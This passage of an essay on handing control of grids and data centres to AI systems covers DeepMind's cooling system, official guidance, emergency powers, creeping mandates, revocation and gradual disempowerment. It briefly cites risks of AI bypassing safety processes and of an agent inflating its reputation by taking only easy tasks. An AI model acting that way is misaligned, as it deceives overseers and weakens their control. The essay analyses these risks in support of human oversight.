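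Another company might divide the work differently. If a town had fought for years over its avenue of lime trees, trimming them would be a matter for the council, even if the job were cheap.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has already transferred control over physical infrastructure to an AI system in stages. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Richard Evans and Jim Gao, 2016) describes a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers. In a test at a working data centre, energy used for cooling fell by up to 40% while the recommendations were on and rose again when they were off. Staff still reviewed and carried out the recommendations.

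The staff found this laborious. In August 2018, Chris Gamble and Jim Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system now controlled the cooling directly at several sites. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings that would use the least energy within safety limits. It discarded any option whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The site's own control system then checked each instruction against limits set by the operators, who could turn off AI control at any time and return the site to its ordinary rules. Average energy savings grew from 12% to around 30% over some months as the system collected more data.

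DeepMind later tried the method outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live tests at two commercial facilities. By then, Gao had co-founded Phaidra to sell AI control to industrial plants.

The developers measured all these figures themselves, against different baselines, so the drop from 40% to 9% does not mean that the method got worse. The case is good evidence that an organisation can hand over control step by step and keep a working way to take it back. But it is much closer to dispatch than to the transmission line, because Google owned the equipment and paid the electricity bill, sensors revealed mistakes quickly, and no one lost a home as a result of the system's decisions.

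### Official guidance for critical infrastructure

The main official advice on such systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. "Operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment, such as turbines and circuit breakers.

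The agencies ask operators to understand the particular risks of AI, check that it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and failsafes. The dangers they name include models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. A model can drift even if its software stays the same. As a pump wears out, for example, a model trained on data from the pump when it was new will predict its behaviour less and less accurately. This is a reason for a grant of authority to expire even without an upgrade.

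The US National Security Agency added guidance in October 2026 on "zero trust", which means checking users, devices and communications continuously instead of trusting whatever is already inside a network. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the guidance is mainly for national security and defence systems. A regional electricity company could still use the idea and check the system's authority at every order, as Shajari proposes.

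### Emergencies too fast for people

A fault on a power line can destroy equipment in less than a second, which is too fast for a person to approve the response. Grid companies solved this problem long ago with protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a short circuit. A relay takes only the actions that people authorized beforehand.

Fast automatic action can also spread a failure. In August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a major line that had no short circuit because the relay, as set, could not distinguish heavy load at low voltage from a distant fault. Other lines then failed in a cascade, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A person could not have intervened at that moment, but engineers could have chosen different settings earlier.

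The company can treat an AI system's emergency powers in the same way. The regulator might let the system cut supply to whole districts for at most 30 minutes, in an order that puts hospitals last. Ranking hospitals, schools and factories is a question of values, which people have time to settle before the storm. The authority would lapse after 30 minutes unless an operator renewed it, and the company would have to publish what the system did with it. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, the system may lack the authority to do something useful. The company has to weigh that risk against the damage that broader emergency powers could do on an ordinary day.

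### Mandates that grow with each success

Suppose the board lets the system spend up to $100,000 on any one project and doubles the limit after every good year. After ten good years the limit is $102 million, enough for a power line. No single increase looked reckless, and the board never discussed whether the system should decide which power lines to build.

Growth of this kind can be sensible. Google's operators worked with the system's recommendations for two years before it took direct control of the cooling, and the task stayed the same. The danger is that people will treat a good record on one kind of decision as a reason to grant authority over another. Ten thousand correct orders for tree-trimming are little evidence that a system can choose well between a power line and a gas plant. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple,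 low-risk tasks.

The company can slow this growth by requiring evidence from decisions of the same kind, and by letting only the body that set the ceiling change it. The board should also compare each proposed limit with the original one instead of last year's. In the example, it would see in the fourth year that the proposed limit was eight times what it first thought safe. Expiry also helps, because it requires the system's supporters to argue for renewal instead of leaving its critics to argue for revocation. However, a board that has come to trust the system may still renew every grant without reading it.

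### Competitors that delegate more

A company that keeps people involved in its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. The electricity company has a monopoly over its wires, so nobody will build a rival line even if its board takes three months to decide. But its contractors have competitors, so they could lose business this way.

Suppose two contractors bid for the line, and human checks on their planning software would cost each of them $2 million. Without the checks, the chance of a serious accident rises by one percentage point. The accident would cause $500 million in damage, of which the contractor would pay $100 million. Dropping the checks saves a contractor $2 million and adds $1 million to its expected losses, so it is $1 million better off on average. Everyone else's expected losses rise by $4 million. A contractor that keeps the checks has to charge more and may lose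 the contract.

If the company or the regulator requires the checks from every bidder, no bidder gains by dropping them. Tomašev and colleagues call such requirements "safety floors" and argue that competitive markets for AI agents will need them. But a floor works only where somebody can enforce it. The regulator can inspect contractors in its region but perhaps not a transformer factory abroad, and a country that sets strict floors may worry about losing the factory. Delegating more also doesn't always make a firm more competitive. The AI-run shops described earlier lost money on mistakes that a person would have caught.

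### Revocation that stops being practical

The right to withdraw authority is of little use if the company cannot manage without the system. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, calls for more resilient infrastructure. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), it cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The question was about manual operation in general, and "fully" is a demanding standard. Still, many of these organisations would struggle to do without their existing automation for a week, even before they handed any planning to an autonomous system.

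Dependence also weakens the company's position against its vendor. Suppose the system wastes $8 million a year and the company expects to keep it for three more years, at a total cost of $24 million. If returning to human planners would cost $30 million, the company will put up with the waste, and the vendor knows it. If the company had kept a small planning team and usable copies of its data, so that switching cost $10 million, it would switch. Keeping the team costs money every year, and in good years cutting it will look like a saving.

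Tomašev and colleagues suggest deliberately giving people some tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, so that they keep their skills. The company's engineers might plan one week of maintenance in every ten without the system, and the control room might run dispatch without it for a day each season. These drills would also test the off-switch, since, as Zhu and Cai note, having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective. Drills are harder to arrange for decisions that come up every few years, such as the choice of a line, so the company might have a separate team plan each large project without the system and compare the results.

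### Gradual disempowerment

Even if every company wrote good terms, people might lose control of the larger system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without a sudden takeover or any AI that seeks power. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people influence them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because firms and states need human work. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content.

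If AI did most of the work, a state that lived on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for citizens to win their power back. Firms that kept strict human oversight would lose to firms that gave it up. People would stop training for work they expected AI to take over, which would make the handover harder to avoid. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but control less and less of the economy, from one in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. They think the loss of control could become irreversible, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

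This is a serious objection to relying on the terms of individual grants. Even if the maintenance manager revokes one system's authority, she cannot bring back the engineers her industry has lost. Every grant could work as its terms require, and the grants together could still leave people with little influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of lost control include only feedback that speeds the loss and leave out feedback that would slow it. People notice what is happening to them, disagree about what it means, and organise. He expects conflict over AI, perhaps severe, and thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt societies before the technology arrives.

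Jedlička is right that opposition belongs in any forecast. Companies that try to build across farmland, for example, soon meet it. But opposition can fail, partly because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, people who have lost their economic importance have less to bargain with. A strike achieves little if software can do the strikers' jobs. Jedlička himself lists "lock-in", in which earlier choices become hard to reverse, among the forces that scenarios should include. Both papers rely on theory and history, and neither can establish how likely its outcome is.

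If the concern is how much authority companies have delegated in total, someone has to track it across all of them. A regulator that oversees twenty electricity companies could record which decisions each has delegated, to which vendor, and how long each could operate without that vendor's system. Regulators already require spare generating capacity that most companies would not pay for on their own. They could also require spare human capacity, so that some companies would still have people who knew how to plan a grid if one vendor's system failed everywhere in the same week.
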